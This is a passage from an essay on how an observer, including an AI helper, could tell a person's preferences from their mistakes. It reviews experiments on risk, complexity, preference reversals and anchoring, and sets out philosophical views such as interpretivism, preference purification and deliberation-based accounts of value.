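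The difference doesn't show which answer is biased. In the morning, the woman may be forgetting how much she enjoyed the cake, or she may want to sound healthy. In Kokotajlo's example of the man who claims to care about the poor, his words are probably the misleading part. People also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly. Someone who declined overpriced insurance will wish he had bought it if his house burns down.

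People can also report how confident they are in a choice, and some economists treat low confidence as a sign of error. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with choices between a certain amount and a chance of winning $30. The certain amount was $1 more than the gamble's expected value in about half the choices and $1 less in the others, so someone who cared only about expected value would take it about half the time. People took the certain amount 78% of the time when they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, but only 43% of the time when they rated it lower. If low confidence indicates a mistake, then people preferred the certain amount and took the gamble by mistake.

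Bernheim and colleagues doubted this interpretation, so they asked 600 more people to make similar choices and explain their lack of confidence by picking from eight reasons. Four of the reasons, such as not having understood the options, implied that the person might have chosen badly, but the other four, such as finding the options almost equally good, did not. People often picked reasons from the second group. Someone who takes a gamble, for example, may be unsure of her choice only because she might lose, so an observer who treated all low confidence as a sign of error would misread her.

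### Timing decisions and tracking eyes

Choices alone can't show whether someone has a strong preference or is just careful, but response times can help. In the *drift diffusion model*, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a boundary on one side. If the balance drifts towards the better option at a rate v, each boundary is a distance b from the start, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

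P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

If v is proportional to the difference in value, the first formula is softmax choice. A person with a b of 1 and a v of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does a person with a b of 2 and a v of 0.5. But the first person takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second 3.05, so their response times show which has the stronger preference and which is more careful.

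This works only if the drift reflects what people want. The woman may reach for the cake in half a second because she is tempted or acting out of habit. A fast choice suggests that something pulled her strongly towards the cake, but it doesn't show whether she would endorse that choice.

Eye movements can reveal what someone overlooked. In 2010, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel tracked people's eyes as they chose between snacks they had already rated. In the model that fitted best, a snack counted for about 30% of its value while the person was looking at the other one. Suppose a man rates crisps at 4 and chocolate at 5. While he looks at the crisps, he moves towards choosing them at a rate proportional to 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. While he looks at the chocolate, he moves towards choosing it at a rate proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. If he spends 65% of the time looking at the crisps,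 he will probably choose them, although he likes chocolate more.

An observer who knew only the man's choice would infer the wrong preference. But to call the choice a mistake, the observer must trust his earlier ratings, which are another kind of report. People may also look longer at things because they want them. Experimenters can partly rule this out by controlling how long each snack is visible. When they have done so, longer viewing has made people somewhat more likely to choose a snack they like.

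Researchers have begun to use the same model for gambles. *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices* reports that complexity affects how long people take, how consistently they choose and how much weight they give to rare outcomes. Some apparent attitudes to risk may therefore be reactions to complexity.

### Taking the risk out of a gamble

An experimenter can test this by keeping the complexity and removing the risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes each contained $25 and the other 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box chosen at random, so it gave a 90% chance of $25. As a *mirror*, it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50. The two looked almost identical on screen, but the mirror involved no risk, so anyone who wants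 more money should value it at exactly $22.50.

Each participant valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a guaranteed amount that rose by $1 in each row of a list. To test loss aversion, two of the 12 tasks instead measured how large a possible gain had to be before people would accept a possible loss. The main experiment had 184 participants, and several variations and an earlier run brought the total to 673.

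With the lotteries, people treated small and large chances as prospect theory predicts and gave losses extra weight, and they did much the same with the mirrors. For example, a mirror with 50 boxes of $14 and 50 boxes of −$10 pays $2 for certain, but someone who gives losses one and a half times the weight of gains will turn it down. Measured by the average size of people's deviations, the pattern for small and large chances was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong.

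People who showed the pattern in one kind of task tended to show it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, as the usual interpretation of prospect theory would predict. Three-quarters said they used identical or mostly similar strategies for both.

Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value. He recommended that policymakers not try to satisfy these apparent preferences. If he is right, the extra weight that people give to a 5% chance, as described by prospect theory, is mostly an error, and a helper should correct it.

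He also tried to rule out simpler explanations. Using four boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic easier but hardly changed the results. Changing how people stated their valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. University students with more training and five times the incentives still showed the pattern in mirrors, but more weakly than in the main experiment.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

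Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (February 2025) and attributed the original results to a confusing experiment. Before the tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how lotteries paid and four about mirrors, and 75% had made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median participant valued mirrors at or close to what the mirrors paid, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

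Uri Simonsohn, who co-wrote the comment, gave further evidence on the blog Data Colada. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. The rate in earlier studies was about 3%. Even among participants who had answered every question correctly, 12.4% gave incoherent answers, a higher rate than in any of the earlier studies.

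Simonsohn thinks some participants mistook mirrors for lotteries, but he also points out that careless answers can imitate prospect theory. A mirror with ten boxes of $25 pays $2.50, which is near the bottom of the scale, so random answers are usually too high. One with 90 such boxes pays $22.50, so random answers are usually too low. Suppose a quarter of participants choose any value from $0 to $25 at random and the rest answer perfectly:

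| Boxes containing $25 | Correct value | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 90 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $20 |

On average, people appear to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, although no individual does either. Careless people would also answer badly in both kinds of task, which could explain why errors in the two are correlated. The revised comment, which Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* in July, also attributes the apparent loss aversion in mirrors to noisy answers.

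Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the result disappears only when his critics both exclude everyone who made an error and switch from the mean to the median. If they keep the mean, the people who made no errors still show the whole pattern in mirrors, and their deviations from the correct value are still correlated across the two tasks. About 75% of deviations go in the direction prospect theory predicts, whether or not the people who made errors are included.

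He also argues that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the share who made an error on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went along. Of the questions that could reveal whether someone had confused mirrors with lotteries, only 10% of people made errors suggesting this confusion on every one. People who made more errors in training also showed more of the pattern in lotteries, but confusing mirrors with lotteries should have affected only the mirrors.

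This is a good answer to the claim that most people thought the mirrors were lotteries, but a weaker one to the claim about careless responses, because these would distort both kinds of task. They also distort the mean more than any other statistic. If people gave random answers spread evenly over the scale, 75% to 90% of them would err in the direction of prospect theory, depending on the task, so Oprea's figure of 75% doesn't rule out random answers.

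Oprea counts careless answers as one way people respond to complexity, and both sides agree that such answers can create false evidence for prospect theory. They disagree about whether his participants resemble those in earlier studies, and the rate of incoherent answers suggests that they don't.

Simpler experiments have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices between pairs of lotteries and pairs of mirrors. In a different experiment by Wu, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but treated mirrors the same in both cases. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a test of the valuation method, in which 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below ten boxes of $25. Those who avoided this mistake valued mirrors much closer to what the mirrors paid.

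### When people know there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this method in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In one task, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. In the riskless version, they chose between $23 and "0.8 × $30", which is $24 for certain. People took the plain amount 76% of the time in the risky tasks and 64% of the time in the riskless ones. Someone who wanted the highest average payoff would have taken it half the time in both.

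The two versions also shared a pattern called the *common ratio effect*. If both chances shrink to a fifth, the choice is between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Expected utility implies people should keep the same preference, but they usually become more willing to try for the $30. Shrinking the chances made people 17 percentage points less likely to choose the safer option, and the matching change to the riskless tasks had an effect of 14 points.

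Other results from Bernheim and colleagues weaken this apparent support for Oprea. The researchers also asked people to fill in a table for each option, showing what every possible draw would pay, and used the tables to identify the riskless tasks that people had understood. In those tasks, both patterns became much weaker, as they did when the instructions emphasised that there was no risk. In the risky tasks, the patterns remained strong even when people filled in the tables correctly.

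The researchers attribute the mistakes that remained in the riskless tasks to causes that don't imply mistakes in the risky ones. For example, people may not have trusted their own arithmetic. Someone who isn't sure that 0.8 × $30 is more than $23 may choose the $23 because it is safer. Her mistake would then result from disliking uncertainty, and she might reasonably dislike it in the risky task too.

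This is strong evidence against reading Oprea's results as proof that attitudes to risk are errors, but it concerns only caution over small amounts and the common ratio effect, not the full pattern he studied. It also doesn't prove that these attitudes are preferences. In about a quarter of the cases where people chose the smaller amount in a riskless task, they had filled in the tables correctly. A test of understanding can therefore miss many mistakes even in an easy task, and probably misses more in a risky one.

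### Would a complete model of the brain help?

Armstrong argues that knowing the mechanism behind someone's choices isn't enough to separate her preferences from her mistakes. He says the observer also needs a correct label for each part of the mechanism, such as "belief" or "preference", and that the mechanism doesn't supply these labels. He was responding to Steven Byrnes, who had asked in a comment on an earlier post whether even a perfect model of the brain would be enough. Armstrong's follow-up post distinguishes three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the observer knows only what the person does in each situation. With *white-box* access, the observer also knows the mechanism. With *structured white-box* access, the observer has the correct labels as well.

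Suppose a scan of the woman who buys salad finds two signals. One gets stronger as food gets closer, and the other depends on how she felt after earlier meals. She eats whatever the two signals together favour. Two observers could agree on every fact about her brain and still disagree about what to serve her. One counts only the second signal as a preference and calls the first temptation. The other counts both as preferences and concludes that she really does want cake when it is near.

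If the scan showed that she had forgotten about the salad by the evening, the observer could rule out temptation as the reason she left it in the fridge. The scan would also count against the degenerate pairs if he assumed, independently of the scan, that the planner and the reward function must match separate parts of the brain.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still made the usual facial movements of rats tasting something pleasant when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. "Wanting" and "liking" therefore depend on partly different mechanisms, which would be hard to discover by watching healthy rats choose food. But this finding doesn't determine whether a helper should give an animal what it seeks or what it enjoys.

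A scan might also find desires that never reach behaviour. For example, a man might want to leave the family business, but his brain blocks every action and remark that this desire would produce. He would have the same complete policy as a man who was happy to stay, so no observer could tell them apart by their behaviour.

The observer would still have to show that the activity was a desire, since it might be a daydream or a thought that the man rejects. One test would be to work out what he would do if nothing stopped him from acting on it. However, removing the block would change him, and his choices afterwards may not show what he wanted before. If he found that he could leave and did so, he might be fulfilling an old wish or acting on an impulse that he had been right to suppress.

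### Standards that people already share

People interpret one another without brain scans, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share normative assumptions, since behaviour alone can't explain the agreement. Armstrong gives some examples of what an observer might need to assume:

- Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay, is a bias.
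- People are at least weakly rational.
- People often don't think of courses of action that they have never seen before.

He hopes that a few examples like these would make much more information usable. Novels, encyclopedias and psychology papers are full of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong. To an observer who doesn't know what a preference is, these remarks are just more behaviour. The observer could predict that a psychologist would write a certain paper without learning anything from it about preferences. Once the observer had a rough idea of the difference between preferences and biases, they could start to use what the paper says.

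Armstrong also describes a pessimistic scenario, in which preferences and biases are too similar for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, resembles a taste. A woman might pay more for chocolate after seeing a large number, just as she might when she is hungry. An observer who has learned that the number creates a bias might conclude that hunger does too, and refuse to let her pay more for lunch when she hasn't eaten. Even if someone corrected him about hunger, he might make the same mistake about music in a restaurant.

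The observer might instead try to copy the part of the human brain that interprets other people. Armstrong notes that this could fail for the same reason. That part may be mixed up with everything else in the brain, and the observer would already need to understand people to know which part to copy.

### Stating the assumptions openly

In papers published in 2007 and 2008, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin made the more modest argument that economists can identify some mistakes from choices if they state their assumptions. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Suppose that after three heads in a row, a woman prefers a bet paying $10 if the next toss is tails to one paying $12 if it is heads. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think tails is more likely. That is false for a fair coin, so a helper who wants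 her to have more money should give her the bet on heads.

Without the assumption about money, her choices can't rule out that she enjoys winning on tails, though few people would find that plausible. The assumption is also narrow enough for critics to see where it fails, as it may with insurance.

Experiments that seem free of normative assumptions often depend on them. Oprea can call any wrong valuation of a mirror a mistake only because he assumes people want more money. Bernheim and colleagues make the same assumption in their riskless tasks.

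They also explain why it is hard to go much further. A person may misunderstand her options, fail to find the best one, or pursue the wrong objective. Researchers can look for evidence that she misunderstood her options, and sometimes that she failed to find the best one. But they can't prove that someone who understands everything has the wrong objective. For example, people who think others have too many sugary drinks often say that the drinkers care too little about their health. They could support this by showing that the drinkers don't know the risks. But if the drinkers know the risks and still think the pleasure is worth it, no further fact about sugar will show that they are wrong.

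### How many assumptions would be enough?

A single assumption can be enough to interpret a bet on a coin. Describing everything a person wants is much harder, because an assumption that works in the case that inspired it may give a strange answer in another.

| Assumption | A case where it helps | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy choices reveal preferences better than hard ones | Someone who gets a digit of pi wrong didn't want to lose her foot | Eating the cake is an easy choice |
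| People want what they approve of | A smoker who wishes to quit doesn't want every cigarette | A man says he cares about the poor to impress people |
| People want more money | Someone who undervalues a mirror has made a mistake | Someone offers half in the ultimatum game to be fair |

These assumptions can also conflict. The woman's easy choice in the evening is cake, but in the morning she approves of salad. The observer needs a further assumption about which matters more, and perhaps another about when to make exceptions.

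An assumption can still apply beyond the cases its author had in mind. The assumption about money applies to thousands of bets that Kőszegi and Rabin never considered, and people can often anticipate how it will fail. Researchers could test broader assumptions as they test other models, by writing them down in advance and applying them to new cases. If a short list of assumptions kept separating preferences from mistakes the way most people do, that would support Armstrong's optimistic scenario, while needing another exception for each new case would support the pessimistic one.

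Such a test would use people's own judgements as the standard, so it would work only where they agree. People agree that someone who loses her foot over a digit of pi has made a mistake, but they disagree about the Allais paradox. In cases like that, an observer who wants a verdict has to choose whose standard to use.

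## Does a person have preferences apart from the model that describes them?

Asking questions, timing decisions and scanning brains can reveal a preference only if the person already has one. A woman who has never considered what a gamble is worth to her may have no answer until someone asks, and her answer may then depend on how they ask. Psychologists call such preferences *constructed*. If most preferences are constructed, an observer may fail to discover what someone wants because the person has no existing preference, rather than because the observer lacks evidence.

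### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. Someone who has a single value for each bet should name a higher price for the one she chose.

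| Experiment | Students | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The percentages show how often students chose that bet. In the third experiment, students could win up to $8, practised beforehand and answered every question three times.

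Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, but about nine in ten of the reversals with selling prices went the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this more formally with a model in which a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and makes accidental errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the first experiment, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25.

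They suggest instead that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Raising the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's made people more likely to price the long shot higher, but had no effect on which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

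These answers could cost people money. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen a safer bet over a long shot three times, but he finally priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for 400. The student would lose 150 points, and the experimenter could then repeat the trades.

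Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students from the third experiment and pressed them to remove such inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing how they could lose points. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. One student said he wouldn't change his answers because his prices and choices came from "two different models".

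The finding has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in Las Vegas. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but found the same reversals.

People may still have preferences between bets despite these reversals. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They attributed about two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing long shots, which means asking more for a bet than the sum they would accept in a direct choice. They attributed only about a tenth to choices that went in a circle. An observer could therefore trust the choices and treat most of the prices as mistakes. But he would need a reason to, because concentrating on what one could lose isn't obviously better than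 concentrating on what one could win.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. They asked each student whether he would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of his social security number, and then asked the most he would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase.

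Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $55.64 for the keyboard on average, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. Each fifth had only 11 students, so these averages are imprecise, but the numbers had a statistically significant effect on the prices for all six products. Although their prices were arbitrary, the students ranked related products consistently, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cheaper trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

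Ariely and colleagues think people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25, her range doesn't determine the answer, but she has to give one. If she says yes, she will price both wines above $25, and the rare one higher. An observer who saw only her later answers would think she had known her preferences all along.

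Dennett had made a similar point about language, using the example of a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer had no number in mind, but once he names one, he has an interest in getting exactly that many.

Students might have just been guessing about products they didn't know, so Ariely and colleagues also had students price an unpleasant noise after hearing it. In one version, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would listen to five more minutes of the noise for that amount. They then named the smallest payments they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for the rest.

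At the end, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had no detectable effect on this ranking. The students therefore seem to have had a fairly stable dislike of the noise, and the arbitrary number affected how they turned that dislike into dollars. This would make their preferences much less arbitrary than the prices alone suggest.

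In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people didn't know whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

Attempts to repeat the original study have had mixed results. Maniadis, Tufano and List tried to repeat it and urged caution about the original in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. In their sample of 116, people who saw a high number asked for 29% more than those who saw a low one, compared with 50% in one of the original experiments. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that this result was consistent with the original and that Maniadis and colleagues had been wrong to call it a failure.

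A larger experiment in Amsterdam was designed so that people knew the number was meaningless. Each of the 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average, and those who rolled low numbers asked for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the original study, students with high numbers were willing to pay at least 57% more for every product than those with low numbers.

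*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on judgements of many kinds. It finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one, or none, when the number is random. Although social security numbers are random, about a third of participants in one earlier study thought theirs was informative about the answer. So some of the students may have taken the number as a hint about the price. If so, they had a false belief, and an observer could correct for it without concluding that they had no preferences.

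The two bodies of evidence fit a moderate view. People often know which of two similar things they like better, but may have no exact price for either. When two things are hard to compare, such as a safer bet and a long shot, people may also lack a settled ranking.

### The best interpretation

According to *interpretivism*, a person believes and wants whatever the best interpretation of her behaviour and circumstances attributes to her. Dennett's mild realism is a version of this view. Interpretivists do not expect to find preferences as separate items in a person's head.

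Donald Davidson developed another version from a problem about language. Suppose a man watches a ketch go by and calls it a yawl. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. A listener can't work out what he means without assuming something about what he believes. Davidson's *principle of charity* is to assume that most of a person's beliefs are true and consistent by the listener's own standards. If the man had a clear view of the boat, he probably uses the word differently.

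David Lewis applied charity to desires as well. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis held that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should make sense of what he does, and that a person with his history could reasonably have them. He later stressed that making sense of behaviour is far too weak a requirement alone, because strange desires combined with strange beliefs can produce ordinary behaviour.

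The second requirement, charity, is a normative assumption that rules out some of the interpretations simplicity could not. For example, the behaviour of the woman who buys salad and eats cake is consistent with her wanting to feel ill and being very bad at achieving it. Charity rules out this interpretation because nothing in her life would explain such a wish.

Charity doesn't always leave a single interpretation. The woman may want to be healthy and give in to temptation, or she may prefer cake and buy salad because she likes to think of herself as someone who eats salad. Either desire would be understandable. Davidson accepted that some interpretations will tie and thought this did no harm. Lewis was more confident that there is a single answer. If someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but very different interpretations of Karl, he would conclude that we had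 not yet found all the constraints.

That was a statement of faith, and it points to the most serious objection to interpretivism. Interpreters who agree on all the facts may still disagree, like the two observers of the woman's brain scan, about whether health or pleasure is the more reasonable thing for her to want. If charity means agreeing with the interpreter's own standards, what she wants depends on who is interpreting her. If it means agreeing with the correct standards, someone has to say what those are. An interpretivist can answer that in such cases there is no fact about which she wants more. That may be true, but someone helping her still has to choose what to give her.

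### A rational agent inside the person

Many economists who study mistakes instead treat a person's choices as a mixture of consistent preferences and errors, and try to remove the errors. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this amounts to imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which can keep the person from acting on the agent's preferences. They object that psychologists have found no such agent, and that economists who rely on the idea have not explained how the agent would form its preferences.

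A man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he thought clearly, his preference might still change with the position of the food rather than settle on one of them. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with the same tastes and feelings, but with unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. This person might still feel more like eating whichever food is at the front. He could know that its position affects him and see nothing wrong with that.

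The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in "On the Econ Within" (2016) that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They need only claim that some choices rest on errors, and that people would be better off without those errors. For example, if a woman puts salt in her coffee because she thinks it is sugar, we don't need a theory of her inner self to know that she would rather have sugar.

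This is a good defence of correcting particular mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler, who thinks tails is due, has a false belief that an economist can point to. But the reply doesn't help with the man in the cafeteria, who believes nothing false about cake or fruit. An economist who calls one of his choices a mistake has to say what the mistake is. It isn't enough that the man would have chosen differently if the food had been arranged differently, because that is true of both choices.

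Infante and colleagues show that a person without any faults might have inconsistent preferences, but they don't show that this is usual. The students who priced keyboards agreed almost unanimously about which product was better, so in many cases correcting mistakes may well leave a consistent order of preferences.

### Ranking only what every frame agrees on

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way to compare options without inferring what underlies people's choices. They describe each choice by the options available and the *frame*, meaning any condition that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how we judge its outcome. The position of food on a counter is one example. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and the other options.

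Suppose a woman chooses a dessert from every possible combination of an apple, a pear and a slice of cake, with either the fruit or the cake at the front:

| Available desserts | Her choice with fruit at the front | Her choice with cake at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear | Apple | Apple |
| Apple, cake | Apple | Cake |
| Pear, cake | Pear | Cake |
| Apple, pear, cake | Apple | Cake |

Suppose a cafeteria customer never takes the pear when she could have the apple, so the apple ranks above the pear. She sometimes takes the apple over the cake and sometimes the cake over the apple, so neither ranks above the other. The same is true of the pear and the cake. A manager who ranks her options this way can replace her pears with apples, but he can't use this ranking to decide whether to offer her cake.

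Bernheim and Rangel proved that such a ranking never runs in a circle, even if the choices do. Suppose a gambler turns down 500 points for a long shot, takes 500 points over a safer bet, and takes the safer bet over the long shot. If he were offered all three, he would have to pick one, and any pick would break the circle in the ranking. For example, if he picks the long shot, he has chosen both it and the safer bet when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other. The long shot still ranks above 500 points, and 500 points above the safer bet.

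The rule may leave too much unranked to be useful. A single contrary choice in one odd frame removes a ranking, and the frames economists care about are usually the ones where people's choices change. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard choices given independent evidence that the person misunderstood or overlooked something. If eye tracking showed that the woman never saw the fruit when the cake was at the front, the analyst could ignore the right-hand column, and both fruits would then rank above the cake. Ignoring the left-hand column instead would put the cake first.

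So the decision about which choices to discard can determine the whole ranking. That decision requires a view about what counts as a mistake, which the rule was supposed to make less important. The rule also counts any mistake that a person makes in every frame as a preference. If the woman wrongly believes that pears are bad for her, and nobody corrects her, she will choose the apple in every frame and the rule will rank it above the pear.

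### Letting people think it over

Christiano, who posed the easy goal inference problem, suspects it has no answer. He thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what a person is really trying to achieve was badly defined than to answer it. He would rather define value through a process of deliberation, guided by the person's own policy, than search for a hidden structure behind that policy.

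For the woman with the salad, this could mean predicting what she would conclude if she had a year to think, reliable medical advice and a chance to try living both ways. The helper would then serve what she would decide on. He would need to predict her well instead of dividing her present behaviour into preferences and biases, and Christiano expects prediction to be the easier task.

But different ways of deliberating may lead her to different conclusions. She might choose salad if she talked to a doctor first and cake if she talked to a chef first. Ariely and colleagues found something like this on a small scale. They asked 44 students to price three equally unpleasant noises, and before each one asked whether they would listen to it for a certain amount. Half saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half saw the same amounts in reverse. The first amount students saw influenced their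 prices more than the last one did. For the last noise, the first group asked for only 45 cents on average, although they had just seen 90 cents, while the second group asked for 63 cents after seeing 10.

Agreement wouldn't show that deliberation had found the right answer either, because the answer a group settles on can depend on where it started. In another experiment, 53 students in eight groups bid for payments to listen to the noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents, and others $1. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the two sets of groups stayed far apart. For a one-minute noise, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups.

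A few minutes of bidding in a laboratory is a poor model for a year of careful thought, so these results show only that the danger is possible. A supporter of deliberation could let the woman choose the process herself, but her choice might also depend on whom she talked to first. Someone eventually has to decide which starting conditions are fair, and her policy can't settle that because it includes what she would say under all of them.

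Deliberation may also change her rather than inform her. After a year of reading medical research, she may care about things that mean nothing to her today. A helper who serves the dinner her later self would approve of might be right, but he can't justify it by saying she wanted it this evening.

### Values that don't fit into a ranking

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton take the doubt further in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024). They accept that people have preferences but think that a ranking of outcomes leaves out too much of what people value. A woman may visit her father because she is kind, because she promised or because she enjoys his company. Her reason affects what she would count as a good visit and what she would do if he moved away or stopped recognising her. On their view, people work out their preferences from values like these, often when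 they need to make a choice, which helps explain why those preferences are sometimes incomplete or unstable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one utility function could represent all of a person's values. Suppose a man can become a lawyer or a musician, and neither career seems better to him. If the two were equal, raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 would make law the better choice. But he may find that neither career seems better even after the rise, although he would rather be a lawyer with the extra money than without it. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because the numbers for law and music would have to be equal both before and after the rise, while the rise would have to increase only the number for law. His preferences violate completeness, and they see nothing irrational in that.

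They therefore propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, rather than try to maximise anyone's inferred utility. The people the system affects would negotiate those standards.

A defender of utility functions can partly answer this by describing outcomes in more detail. "Visiting my father because I promised" and "visiting my father because I enjoy it" can be separate outcomes, each with its own utility. As with Maurice's holidays, though, this needs a rule about which differences matter, and a list of the woman's values might supply one.

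The harder problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is what to do when values conflict. If the woman can't both keep her promise to her father and look after a sick friend, she has to choose, and so does anyone acting for her. Even a rich description of kindness and loyalty doesn't settle which should take priority. A standard for assistants could require them to ask her first, which works when she is available and has made up her mind. If she hasn't, her answer may depend on how the assistant words the question, as answers to Lichtenstein and Slovic's questions did.
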